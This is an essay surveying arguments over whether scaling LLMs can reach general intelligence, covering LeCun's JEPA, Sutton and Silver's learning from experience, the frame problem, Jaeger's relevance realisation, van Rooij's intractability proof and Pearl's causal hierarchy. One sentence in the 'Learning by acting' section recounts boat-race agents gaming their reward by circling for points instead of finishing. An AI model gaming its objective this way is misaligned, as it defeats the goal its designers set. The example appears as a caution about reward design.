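Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks, and left Meta in 2025 to found AMI Labs. He objects to what LLMs learn to predict, not to neural networks themselves. In *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, Kahn (2026) quotes him as saying that LLMs succeed because "language is easy". A model can give a probability to every possible next token, but not to every possible next view from a moving car, because nobody can list all those views.

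LeCun thinks the obvious alternative, training a network to predict the next frame of a video pixel by pixel, is the wrong aim. In a September 2026 keynote at a computer vision conference, reproduced in Chinese in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he asked his audience to imagine a camera filming the corner of a room. The next frame depends on whether somebody walks in or the light changes, which the current frame doesn't show. Training the network to minimize squared error can make matters worse. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the picture with the lowest average error shows two half-transparent balls. Current video generators avoid this blur by sampling one possible future, but they still have to produce every detail in it, including individual leaves and shadows.

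LeCun's remedy is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It predicts a summary of the next observation. This summary, called an embedding, is a list of numbers that the network learns to compute.

| | Predicting words | Predicting pixels | JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A probability for each possible token | A complete image | An embedding of the next observation |
| Error | How little probability the actual token received | Difference from the actual image | Distance from the embedding of the actual observation |
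| Unpredictable detail | The model spreads probability over several tokens | The model must still draw it | The embedding can leave it out |

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a small, simple version. An encoder turns a video frame into an embedding. A second network, the predictor, uses this embedding and an action, such as a movement of a robot arm, to predict the embedding of the next frame. The loss is the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the encoder's embedding of the actual next frame, and gradient descent adjusts both networks to reduce it.

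Without a safeguard, this procedure lets the encoder give every frame the same embedding, so the predictor is always right but has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse, and earlier versions needed elaborate measures to prevent it. Maes and colleagues add a single term to the loss, which penalises the encoder unless the embeddings of different frames spread out in a bell curve in every direction. The encoder must therefore distinguish frames, and it does best when it uses features that the predictor can anticipate, such as the position of a block, rather than unpredictable ones, such as the flicker of a lamp.

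The trained system can plan without reward or further training. It encodes a picture of the goal, such as a block in the right place, and tries random sequences of actions in the predictor. It keeps the sequences whose last predicted embedding comes closest to the goal, generates new ones like them, and repeats. It then carries out the first few actions and plans again from its new observation, because small prediction errors add up over a long sequence. The model has 15 million parameters and takes a few hours to train on one graphics processor. On a task of pushing a block into position, it had an 18 percent higher success rate than its closest rival. It also planned up to 48 times faster than a model that uses a large pretrained vision network. These results show that the method works on simple simulated tasks, but not whether it would work on harder ones.

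The largest test so far used real robots. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model that learned from internet video (more than a million hours, according to the survey *World Models* (2026)) and then from 62 hours of recordings of robots handling objects. It could then pick up and move objects in new surroundings if people supplied the intermediate goals. The model took about 16 seconds to plan each action, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), while a comparable method that generates pixels took about 4 minutes. *World Models* also reports that when the model predicted the next action in kitchen videos, its five best guesses included the right one only about 40 percent of the time.

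Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* reports LeCun's comparison of the data used to train an LLM with the data a child receives. In it, an LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, or 60 terabytes of text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes of visual data per second, or roughly 100 terabytes in total. The comparison is rough, since a child looking at a wall receives many bytes but little new information. The argument is also about data, so a supporter of scaling can accept it and train on video too. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video, about sixty times what the child has seen. JEPA may be a better way to learn from video, but it has not yet matched children's efficiency.

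The strongest reply to LeCun came from robotics in the autumn of 2026. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that GPT-6 Astra can control a robot arm directly by specifying where the gripper should move. Earlier LLMs mostly gave high-level instructions for a specialised model to carry out. Astra succeeded in 95 percent of attempts to place a block in a bowl, compared with 5 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5. It also briefly led a robot-control benchmark, ahead of models built for that task. But it stops for seconds at a time to compute its next movement and is far too large to run on board a robot, so it is not yet very useful in practice.

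LeCun did not change his view. In an October talk reported in The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), he said that robots still can't do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that a safe agent must be able to predict the results of its own actions. Both claims are compatible with Astra's success. But Astra weakens the inference that LLMs cannot act in the physical world because they do not learn by predicting it. A general model with enough training evidently acquired some usable knowledge of space, although nobody had designed it as a world model.

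### Learning by acting

Richard Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* is a founding text for the scaling position, thinks LLMs learn from the wrong kind of data. David Silver, his former doctoral student, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind until 2026, agrees. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they propose agents that learn over long periods from the results of their own actions. Text records what other people did and concluded, so a model that learns to continue it gets no data on what would have happened if the model had tried something else. On this view, more text improves the imitation but does not let the model learn from the results of its own actions.

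Silver's best evidence is AlphaZero, which beat the strongest conventional chess program without learning from human games. In April 2026 he raised more than a billion dollars for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to reach superintelligence the same way. Transformer points out that such a system would not transfer its chess knowledge to other fields, but Silver is betting that its way of learning would transfer.

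The leading laboratories already use reinforcement learning, but they apply it to a model that has first learned from human text. The scaling side can defend this order by pointing out that an agent that starts from nothing and acts at random will almost never write a working program, so it will almost never get a reward to learn from. If it learns from text first, some of its attempts will succeed. Every chess game also ends with a clear result, which most activities outside games don't provide. Silver's approach needs a comparable signal for running a hospital or doing research, and a badly chosen one can train the wrong behavior. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat race learned to go round in circles collecting points and never finished. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that models trained on human writing at least pick up something close to ordinary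 human values.

Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and masters it. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and goes on to have the better career. Training a model on every known programming problem produces something like the first student. More training of the same kind would raise the model's scores without making it more like the second, which is why Sutskever speaks of a return to an "age of research". He is describing a symptom, which a fault in the architecture, the objective or the data could cause.

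One possible reply is that people are less general than they seem. Marblestone suggests that evolution made us good at learning things that matter in a human life, such as faces and social decisions, and that we may have no such advantage in predicting how a protein folds. LeCun made a similar point in his September keynote, saying that people are specialists and that "general intelligence" is a misleading name for what they have. Another reply is that the ability to learn from few examples may itself come from a large amount of earlier training. Understanding Robots describes GEN-1.5, a robot model that was trained on large amounts of physical data and can learn a task from a single human demonstration. When its task was to put a block in a bowl and a sheet of paper covered the bowl, it removed the paper first without being told to. This is one company's demonstration, but it shows the kind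 of generalisation that Sutskever says is missing, in a model trained on more data.

### Where the diagnoses conflict

If Marcus is right about neural networks, LeCun's remedy has the same weakness as the LLMs it is meant to replace. A JEPA is also a neural network trained on examples by gradient descent, and its design doesn't guarantee that it will handle scenes very different from its training videos. The same is true of Silver's agents. If LeCun is right, adding symbols to an LLM is of limited use, because the system would apply its rules to a world it cannot predict.

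Sutton and Chollet interpret the success of AlphaGo, a Go program that combined trained networks with search, differently. Sutton sees such programs as a victory for general methods over human knowledge. Chollet treats AlphaGo as an early hybrid, because he says human programmers designed most of its intelligence, including the search, and learning happened only in specialised parts. Both describe the program accurately, but they disagree about whether a search procedure counts as more computation or as an added part, and so about what would count as evidence for scaling.

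Silver and LeCun disagree about what signal a system should learn from. AlphaZero learned entirely from winning and losing, while Maes and colleagues' JEPA learned from recordings without any rewards and was given a goal only afterwards. Chollet would object to AlphaZero because it played enormous numbers of games against itself, and by his measure a skill that takes so much practice is poor evidence of intelligence.

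Sutskever and Chollet stress how little experience people need to learn something, while LeCun stresses how much a child takes in. Both can be right if years of watching the world later help people learn new tasks quickly. But then a child resembles a pretrained model, which also absorbs a huge amount of data before picking up new tasks from a few examples. The dispute with the scaling side would then be about the kind of data and the training objective, and much less about whether to learn from a lot of data first.

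The remedies can be combined even where the diagnoses differ. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) proposes a neurosymbolic JEPA for controlling robots, which combines the part LeCun wants with the part Marcus wants. The critics also differ in how far they depart from associative learning. LeCun, Sutton and Silver would keep gradual error correction as the main way of learning and change what the system predicts or where its experience comes from, so a success for JEPA would count against LLMs but in favour of associative learning. Chollet and Marcus say that error correction needs to be combined with a component that works with exact rules.

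### How many ideas are missing

Demis Hassabis takes a position between these critics and the scaling side, giving roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. At Davos in January 2026, Kahn reports, he named the gaps: learning from just a few examples, continuing to learn, better long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Several match the critics' complaints, but Hassabis expects to fill them without abandoning current models. He also sets a high standard for AGI, a system with every cognitive ability people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. The *From AGI to ASI* report from his company used the median person as its standard, which a system could meet without the breakthrough that Hassabis thinks may be needed to meet his.

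Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is closer to the pure scaling view. In February 2026 he restated a hypothesis he had formed in 2017, that clever new methods matter less than the amount of compute, the amount of data and the length of training. At Davos he predicted Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. OpenAI is hedging somewhat by hiring Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to look for new architectures.

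The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the best-known survey of researchers' opinions in March 2025. It asked 475 specialists, and according to Infobae, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to general intelligence. The survey predates GPT-6 Astra and the rise in scores on unfamiliar games, so it is a poor guide to what the same people would say now. The figure also combines very different opinions, because someone who expects LLMs to need a better memory and someone who wants to start again without them could both have answered "unlikely".

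## The case that no computation can decide what is relevant

Marcus, LeCun, Sutton and the other critics discussed so far all think a computer program could match human intelligence. A more radical group thinks none will, because a program cannot work out for itself which of the countless facts about a situation matter. This difficulty is called the frame problem, and it began as a technical problem in early AI.

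### The frame problem

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969, when AI researchers hoped that machines could reason about actions by logical deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with a red object in a house. One rule is that painting an object changes its colour, and another is that moving an object changes its position. If someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue. But a machine can deduce from the two rules only that the object is in the garden, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving it changed its colour again.

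Programmers could add rules about what each action leaves unchanged, such as that moving an object does not change its colour. But the number of rules needed is nearly the number of actions times the number of properties, so a program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000. Researchers wanted a single default rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic can't express this rule, because new information never overturns an old conclusion in it, and the conclusion that a moved object kept its colour has to be withdrawn if the object was moved into a pot of paint. Researchers eventually developed logics that allow for such exceptions, and the technical problem is now more or less solved.

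Philosophers saw a wider problem behind the technical one. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett tells the story of a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. R1 finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but has not worked out that pulling the wagon will also move the bomb. Its designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes after R1D1 has proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls, while it is working out how many times the wheels will turn. The third robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant, and is still outside the room ignoring thousands of irrelevant ones when the bomb goes off.

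R2D1 fails because it has to think about a fact to check whether it is relevant. To act in time, it would have to examine the few relevant facts and skip almost everything else it knows without checking it. People seem to do this effortlessly. Dennett points out that he can make a midnight snack without considering whether mayonnaise dissolves knives, yet he would change his plan at once if he heard that the turkey was poisoned.

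Many AI programs took the shortcut of updating only what an action directly changes. A robot that takes a cup from a cupboard updates the cup's location. If there was a spoon in the cup, the robot's record of the spoon's location is now wrong. A programmer can add a rule about the contents of cups, but Jerry Fodor argued that there is no limit, in advance, to what might matter. Fast search doesn't solve this. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but somebody first has to think of searching for them together. Fodor's systematicity argument favoured symbols over networks, but he concluded that even symbolic computation faced a fundamental obstacle in explaining how people form beliefs.

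Fodor also attacked the default rule that most things stay the same. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge therefore changes every particle in the universe from a fridgeon to a non-fridgeon. So the rule works only for a reasoner that already has sensible concepts. This is a good objection to relying on a written rule alone, but a weaker one to a system that learns its concepts, because keeping track of fridgeons would not improve its predictions.

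One reply to the wider problem is that people do not fully solve it either. Novice chess players, for example, overlook consequences they could have worked out from what they know. A machine would then need only rough methods that usually pick out what matters. Fodor answered that this leaves open how such a method decides what to ignore. He was right, but the question has become easier because an engineer can try out imperfect methods and keep those that work. A machine also does not need one central process to inspect every fact, as R2D1 did. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars have proposed that many specialised processes in the brain judge relevance in parallel and contribute what they find to a shared workspace.

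Dennett called the frame problem "everyone's problem, not just a problem for AI", because anybody who believes that thinking has a physical explanation has to explain how people solve it. *Frame Problem* (Lormand, 1998) describes the wider philosophical objections as only superficially related to the original problem, which McCarthy and Hayes found. So neither that problem nor its solution is much evidence about whether computers can judge relevance.

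Neural networks also differ from the robots in the story, which store what they know as separate sentences. An LLM's knowledge is spread across its weights, and it never takes out a fact about mayonnaise and sets it aside. The model learns from examples how to direct its attention, and this avoids R2D1's particular mistake. But it may still favour the wrong parts of a text, and some philosophers argue that a version of the frame problem arises for networks too. Experiments on distraction and open-ended work can test how well a trained model picks out what is relevant.

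### Dreyfus on skill and concern

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought relevance comes from bodily skill and from caring how things turn out. A driver brakes when a ball rolls into the road without first listing the facts about the street. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that AI researchers were wrong to treat such skills as rules applied to facts. Dennett found many of Dreyfus's complaints "somewhat impressionistic", but noticed that they kept coming close to the frame problem, which Dreyfus never mentioned by name.

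Dreyfus later made a more precise argument about contexts. Suppose again that a robot takes a cup from a cupboard. If it is making tea, the relevant fact is that it can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant fact is that the shelf is now clear. A programmer might write a separate list of relevant facts for each context, but the robot would then have to recognise which context it was in by picking out the relevant features of its surroundings. Which features are relevant depends on a wider context, which the robot would also have to recognise. Dreyfus concluded that the programmer faces an endless regress.

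Dreyfus's main target was symbolic AI, in which programmers write the facts and rules. According to Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, Dreyfus traced its problems to the assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour. He was therefore more interested in machines that worked in other ways. Rodney Brooks's robots react to their surroundings without reasoning over a detailed description of them, but Dreyfus complained that they responded only to fixed features and not to changes in what those features meant.

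Dreyfus had a higher opinion of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman's model of the brain. In this model, neurons settle into stable patterns of activity called attractors, much as a ball rolls into one of several hollows, and past experience shapes the hollows. Each pattern corresponds to a way of responding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dreyfus was impressed because the attractors record what matters without being representations or associations. Replacing symbolic AI with associative learning would therefore not have been enough to satisfy him. But a computer can simulate neurons settling into a pattern, so his approval of Freeman's model is hard to turn into an argument against all computation.

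Dreyfus also did not explain how people work out what is relevant in an unfamiliar situation. He said that they can step back and do so because they are familiar with how things in the world behave. Training is supposed to give a neural network roughly that kind of familiarity, built up from experience. If Dreyfus was right, the experience would have to include having a body and needing things, and text would be a poor substitute. That is a serious reason to doubt LLMs, but it leaves open whether a robot could learn what is relevant.

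### Uses that nobody can list

More recent critics have tried to extend the argument to every possible program. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base their version on affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that a situation presents to someone with a goal. An open door, for example, is an opportunity to someone who wants to leave. Their argument has four steps:

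1. A general intelligence must be able to find new affordances, such as new uses for familiar objects.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance.
3. An algorithm can deal only with possibilities that someone can define in advance.
4. Therefore no algorithm can find new affordances as organisms do, and human-level general intelligence is impossible on a computer, with or without a robot body.

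*The World Is Not a Theorem* supports the second step with the example of an engine block. Besides driving a car, an engine block can serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold bottles of wine in its cylinders, keep papers from blowing away, or crack a coconut with one of its corners. Nobody could deduce its use for cracking coconuts from its use as a paperweight. *Emergence of Organisms* makes the same point about the indefinitely many uses of a screwdriver.

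It is plausible that no complete list of uses exists, but an algorithm doesn't need one. A short set of grammatical rules can generate endlessly many sentences, and a chess program can evaluate positions that have never occurred before. A program can also find a new use without deducing it from another use. For example, it can compare an engine block's weight and hard corners with what cracking a coconut requires, and then try it. The robot model GEN-1.5 removed a sheet of paper from a bowl before putting a block in, although nobody had told it about this obstacle.

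A defender could reply that every program still has a fixed input and output format. But a person's senses and muscles also limit what they can notice and do, and people still find new uses for things. Roli and colleagues need to show that a program's limits are worse in kind, and the fact that nobody can write the list does not show this. A commenter in the forum thread *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* raises a similar objection to the claim that an algorithm has no internal history from which to act, since an LLM has its trained weights and the text it has processed so far.

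Roli and colleagues also described mathematical insight as non-algorithmic. They cited Andrew Wiles, who compared his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling around in a series of dark rooms and finding the light switch in each. By late 2026 AI systems had proved several famous conjectures. Either algorithms can produce this kind of insight, or major discoveries in mathematics don't require it. These proofs don't refute the wider argument, because a proof has a precise standard of success, which most situations lack. However, Roli and colleagues allow that computers might achieve "quite impressive and general abilities" without true general intelligence, so it is hard to say what result would show that they were wrong.

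### Relevance as a property of living things

Johannes Jaeger has since developed the argument with other colleagues in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as a formal game, every problem is precisely defined. Organisms live in a large world, where clues are scarce and ambiguous and most problems are poorly defined. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to turn the situation into one with a goal and a limited set of options. Jaeger and colleagues call this ability "relevance realization".

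Jaeger and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully capture how organisms select what is relevant. Solving a problem by formal search requires a defined set of possibilities, so something must first have selected the relevant features. These features have no property in common across all situations, and nobody can list them in advance. Treating the selection as another search problem would require another defined set of possibilities, and so on without end. Since organisms do select what is relevant, Jaeger and colleagues conclude that they don't do it by computation.

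Their own explanation begins with the fact that an organism makes itself. A cell's enzymes drive the reactions that produce its parts, including new enzymes, and if this stops, the cell dies. Some things are therefore good or bad for the cell, whatever anyone else wants from it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison distinguishes what matters to it, without being aware of it. On this view, a computer program has only the goals that people give it and nothing is good or bad for the program itself, so nothing is relevant to it. Jaeger (2023) adds that computers keep software as separate as possible from hardware, while organisms have no such division.

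The bacterium is also a problem for the regress argument. Jaeger and colleagues say that its responses evolved by trial and error over many generations. No bacterium had to define the relevant features first; those with unsuitable responses left fewer descendants. Training a neural network also keeps what works, without anyone defining relevance in advance. It is unclear why selection could stop the regress for bacteria but not for neural networks.

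Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the bacterium's goal is its own, whereas engineers choose what a network learns to do. This is a real difference, but it concerns where goals come from. Dennett's robot got its goal from its designers and could still have saved the battery if it had noticed the bomb on the wagon. It is not obvious why the robot would have had to fear death to notice the bomb. The argument is stronger against a machine that is supposed to decide for itself what is worth doing.

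Brains and cells are physical systems, and Jaeger and colleagues say their account requires no new physics. So if a computer could simulate the physics of a cell precisely enough, the simulated cell should respond to simulated sugar as the real one responds to sugar. They reply that a simulation can approximate an organism but never capture it completely. They base this on a claim by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, which they call a conjecture, and on an analogy with Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich, consistent system of mathematics leaves some truths unprovable. But Gödel's theorem is not about which physical processes a computer can simulate, and it does not prevent computers from proving a great deal of mathematics.

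The concession about approximation matters most for the debate over compute. If an imitation of relevance realization noticed the bomb as reliably as a person does, whatever it lacked would make no practical difference in that task. The critics would have to identify tasks in which every imitation must fail. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) argues for a different barrier, but it at least offers five testable predictions, each with a named family of benchmarks and a result that would refute the prediction.

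### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that Dreyfus was right about symbolic AI, but they replace his philosophy with an argument from mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue as follows:

1. A machine with general intelligence would need to be at least comparable to a human being.
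2. The only way to build one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain and nervous system are a complex system.
5. Artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to any software anyone might invent, and say that machines will not reach even the general intelligence of crows. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but argue that people cannot use those laws to calculate what something so complex will do. They compare general machine intelligence to a perpetual motion machine, which no amount of engineering can produce.

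In their third step, they confuse predicting a system with producing similar behaviour. A weather model can simulate realistic storms, even though it can't predict whether it will rain in a particular town three months from now because tiny errors in its starting data grow too quickly. Similarly, a machine could hold a sensible conversation without predicting what any particular person would have said, just as old friends talk without being able to predict each other's every sentence.

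The claim that emulation is the only way is also doubtful. AlphaZero mastered chess without modelling a chess player's nervous system. Landgrebe and Smith consider and reject other routes to general intelligence, and they can fairly say that chess is a narrow skill. Conversation is a better test, since one of their sections is called "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". In an endorsement printed in the book, the philosopher Ernie Lepore summarised their reasoning as being that AI applies patterns from old dialogues, which never work because every dialogue is different. Since the book appeared in August 2022, LLMs have learned to converse fluently on a vast range of subjects by learning patterns from old text, so it was wrong to conclude that conversation machines must fail because every dialogue is different.

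Landgrebe and Smith could still maintain that no machine will equal people in every kind of conversation, but the comparison with perpetual motion would then be misleading. The conservation of energy rules out even a machine that produces slightly more energy than it uses, but the lack of an exact model of the brain doesn't rule out ever better approximations or indicate where they would have to stop improving.

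### The theorem about learning from human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person could exist. But they claim to prove that nobody can find one by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. This would be a barrier to training and resources, not to representation.

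They imagine an engineer called Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Each situation, s, is a string of n ones and zeros, and a limited number of behaviours, B_s, out of all possible behaviours, B, would be human-like in it. She must find a program, A, within a given limit on size, such that

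Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing, which is 5 percent if 5 of 100 possible behaviours would be human-like. The second term is the margin by which the program must beat guessing. This margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia can fail on some attempts, as long as her chance of success also shrinks no faster than one divided by a fixed power of n.

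A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n. If n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that Dr. Ingenia's problem is intractable by showing that a fast solution to it would also solve another problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed to be hard in 2022. In Hirahara's problem, someone receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and must tell whether some small, fast program always gives the right answer or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem guarantees that one of these is true.

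Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always met her standard. She could run it several times on Hirahara's examples and test the resulting programs on new ones. The best program would clearly beat a coin toss if a perfect program existed, and not otherwise, so she would have solved Hirahara's problem quickly. Nearly all complexity theorists believe, though nobody has proved, that the hardest problems of this class, including Hirahara's, have no fast solution. If they are right, her method cannot exist.

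Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it properly. They apply the result to the whole mind and to single capacities such as language. The theorem already allows a very poor approximation, so arguing that an approximation would be good enough does not refute it.

However, *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. Dr. Ingenia was supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the proof gives her method Hirahara's examples, which need not resemble anything people do. If a method worked well on human behaviour but failed on those examples, there would be no contradiction. The theorem rules out only a method that can learn from every source of data that a fast program could generate, and computer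 scientists have known since the 1980s that such a method is unlikely to exist.

Guerzhoy shows the gap by replacing human behaviour with another task. The same proof would imply that learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones is intractable, but it is easy. The proof would also apply to ImageNet, a collection of photographs that neural networks learned to classify in 2012. Convolutional networks succeeded because their design suits natural images. Human behaviour is also highly structured. For example, a record of people playing chess consists almost entirely of legal moves. A learner designed for that structure could succeed where a method meant for every possible source of data would fail.

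A hard general problem can have easy special cases. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of choosing true or false for each of many variables so that every condition in a list holds. No one knows a fast method for the general problem, but one exists when each condition involves only two variables. To show that learning from people is hard, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

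They might try to do so by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms whose results are extremely hard to learn from examples, such as codes that scramble a message so thoroughly that the output looks random. Guerzhoy answers that people can do little of this in their heads. They use pen and paper, and if the data include their written steps, learning becomes much easier. If the data leave out a secret key, nobody could learn to predict the coded message, but this would not show anything interesting about human intelligence.

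Children raise a further difficulty for applying the theorem more widely, because they learn to behave like people from limited experience and with brains of limited size. The natural explanation is that evolution has given them a head start, but if so, the right starting point can make the problem manageable. Evolution took an enormous amount of time to find that starting point, and engineers might not find an equivalent. The theorem does not prove that they can't, however, and they can learn from the results of evolution instead of repeating its search.

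The claim that existing systems fail even Dr. Ingenia's low standard also fits badly with what language models do. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the human behaviour is writing the next word. Even Chinchilla predicts the next token far better than a random choice among tens of thousands would. This counts against using the theorem to dismiss existing systems, though it does not refute the theorem itself, which concerns how difficulty grows as situations become more complex.

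Guerzhoy does not claim to prove the opposite, that a machine can learn human-like behaviour in a reasonable time. Human behaviour may still be one of the hard cases. A proof either way would need a mathematical description of what people do in all the situations they meet, which nobody has.

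## Whether a learner of associations can learn causes

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, has argued that a system that only observes the world can learn which things occur together, but not what would happen if somebody changed one of them. He argues that even unlimited computing power and data would not remove this limit, because it comes from the kind of data the system learns from.

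### Seeing, doing and imagining

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. The lowest is seeing, or association. One question at this level is how likely a customer who buys toothpaste is to also buy floss, which a shop can answer by counting receipts. Statisticians write the answer as P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurred.

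The middle level is doing, or intervention, which covers questions such as what will happen to sales if the shop doubles its prices. Predictions from old receipts may be wrong, because the shop may have raised prices before only when demand was unusually strong. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when somebody sets x, overriding its usual causes.

The highest level is imagining, or reasoning about counterfactuals. Suppose Joe left college after two years and now earns a certain salary. What would he earn now if he had finished? No experiment can answer this directly, because nobody can rerun Joe's life.

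A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about interventions and associations, but the reverse does not hold. Pearl wrote that passive observation alone cannot reveal the effect of an intervention, "regardless of how big the data". He placed deep learning on the lowest of these levels, association, beside ordinary curve-fitting. He argued that a more sophisticated training objective would not help if the system still only optimised some property of the data it had observed.

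### Two worlds with the same data

A small example with two variables, X and Y, shows the difficulty. In world 1, X is a fair coin toss, and Y copies X with probability 0.8 and otherwise takes the opposite value. In world 2, a hidden fair coin toss, Z, sets X, and Y copies Z in the same way. In this second world, X predicts Y but does not cause it, just as a falling barometer predicts rain without causing it.

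| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with X = 1, Y = 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Share of cases with X = 1, Y = 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of cases with X = 0, Y = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share of cases with X = 0, Y = 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that Y = 1 when X happens to be 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance that Y = 1 when somebody forces X to be 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Only the last row differs. Forcing X to 1 in world 2 does not affect the hidden coin, so Z is still 1 half the time. The chance that Y is 1 is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

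A network that learns to predict Y from X will approach the same answer, 0.8, and the same lowest possible loss, about 0.50, in both worlds. A million more observations or a larger network would bring it closer to those figures but would not help it distinguish the two worlds. A hundred forced trials would almost certainly distinguish them, since they would produce about 80 ones in world 1 and about 50 in world 2.

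Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that this situation is typical. They describe a system as a list of equations, each of which sets one variable from other variables and from chance factors outside the system. An intervention replaces an equation with a fixed value. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that in almost every such system, complete information about one level leaves some questions on the next level open. "Almost every" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions. The theorem assumes finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops.

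An association in observed data can suggest the opposite of what an intervention would do. In one example, 74 percent of the people who took a drug survived, compared with 32 percent of those who did not. Yet only 25 percent would survive if everyone were given the drug, compared with 40 percent if nobody were. The drug saves people with a natural resistance to the disease and kills everyone else, and doctors had mostly given it to resistant people.

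Experiments likewise cannot answer some counterfactual questions. Suppose a trial finds that half of all patients recover and half die, with or without a certain drug. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half. If a patient took the drug and died, they would have died anyway in the first case, but would have recovered without it in the second. Repeating the trial on more patients would not show which explanation is right.

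The theorem applies to a learner who knows nothing about the system except the data. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against treating it as a general proof that nobody can infer causes from observations. If doctors had recorded who was resistant, and knew that nothing else influenced both treatment and survival, their records would be enough to work out the drug's effect. Among people who took the drug, all the resistant ones survived and none of the others did. Resistant people make up 25 percent of the population, so giving everyone the drug would save 25 percent.

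Sometimes weaker assumptions are enough. If A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, then both must cause C, provided there are no hidden common causes, no causal loops and no effects that exactly cancel out. But assumptions like these have to come from outside the data.

The theorem still stands, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) uses it as an established result. It applies beyond neural networks, so a symbolic program or a human scientist who could only watch the two coin worlds could not tell them apart either. The question for AI is therefore whether its training data are also limited to passive observation.

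### Text that reports experiments

An LLM learns associations between words, but much of the text it is trained on describes what happened when people intervened. A medical paper gives the results of a trial, and a programmer's forum post explains which change fixed the bug. For the coin worlds, one sentence reporting that in 52 of 100 forced trials Y came up 1 would be enough to identify world 2. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) makes this reply to Pearl directly, pointing out that the results of an experiment are still interventional data for someone who only reads the paper.

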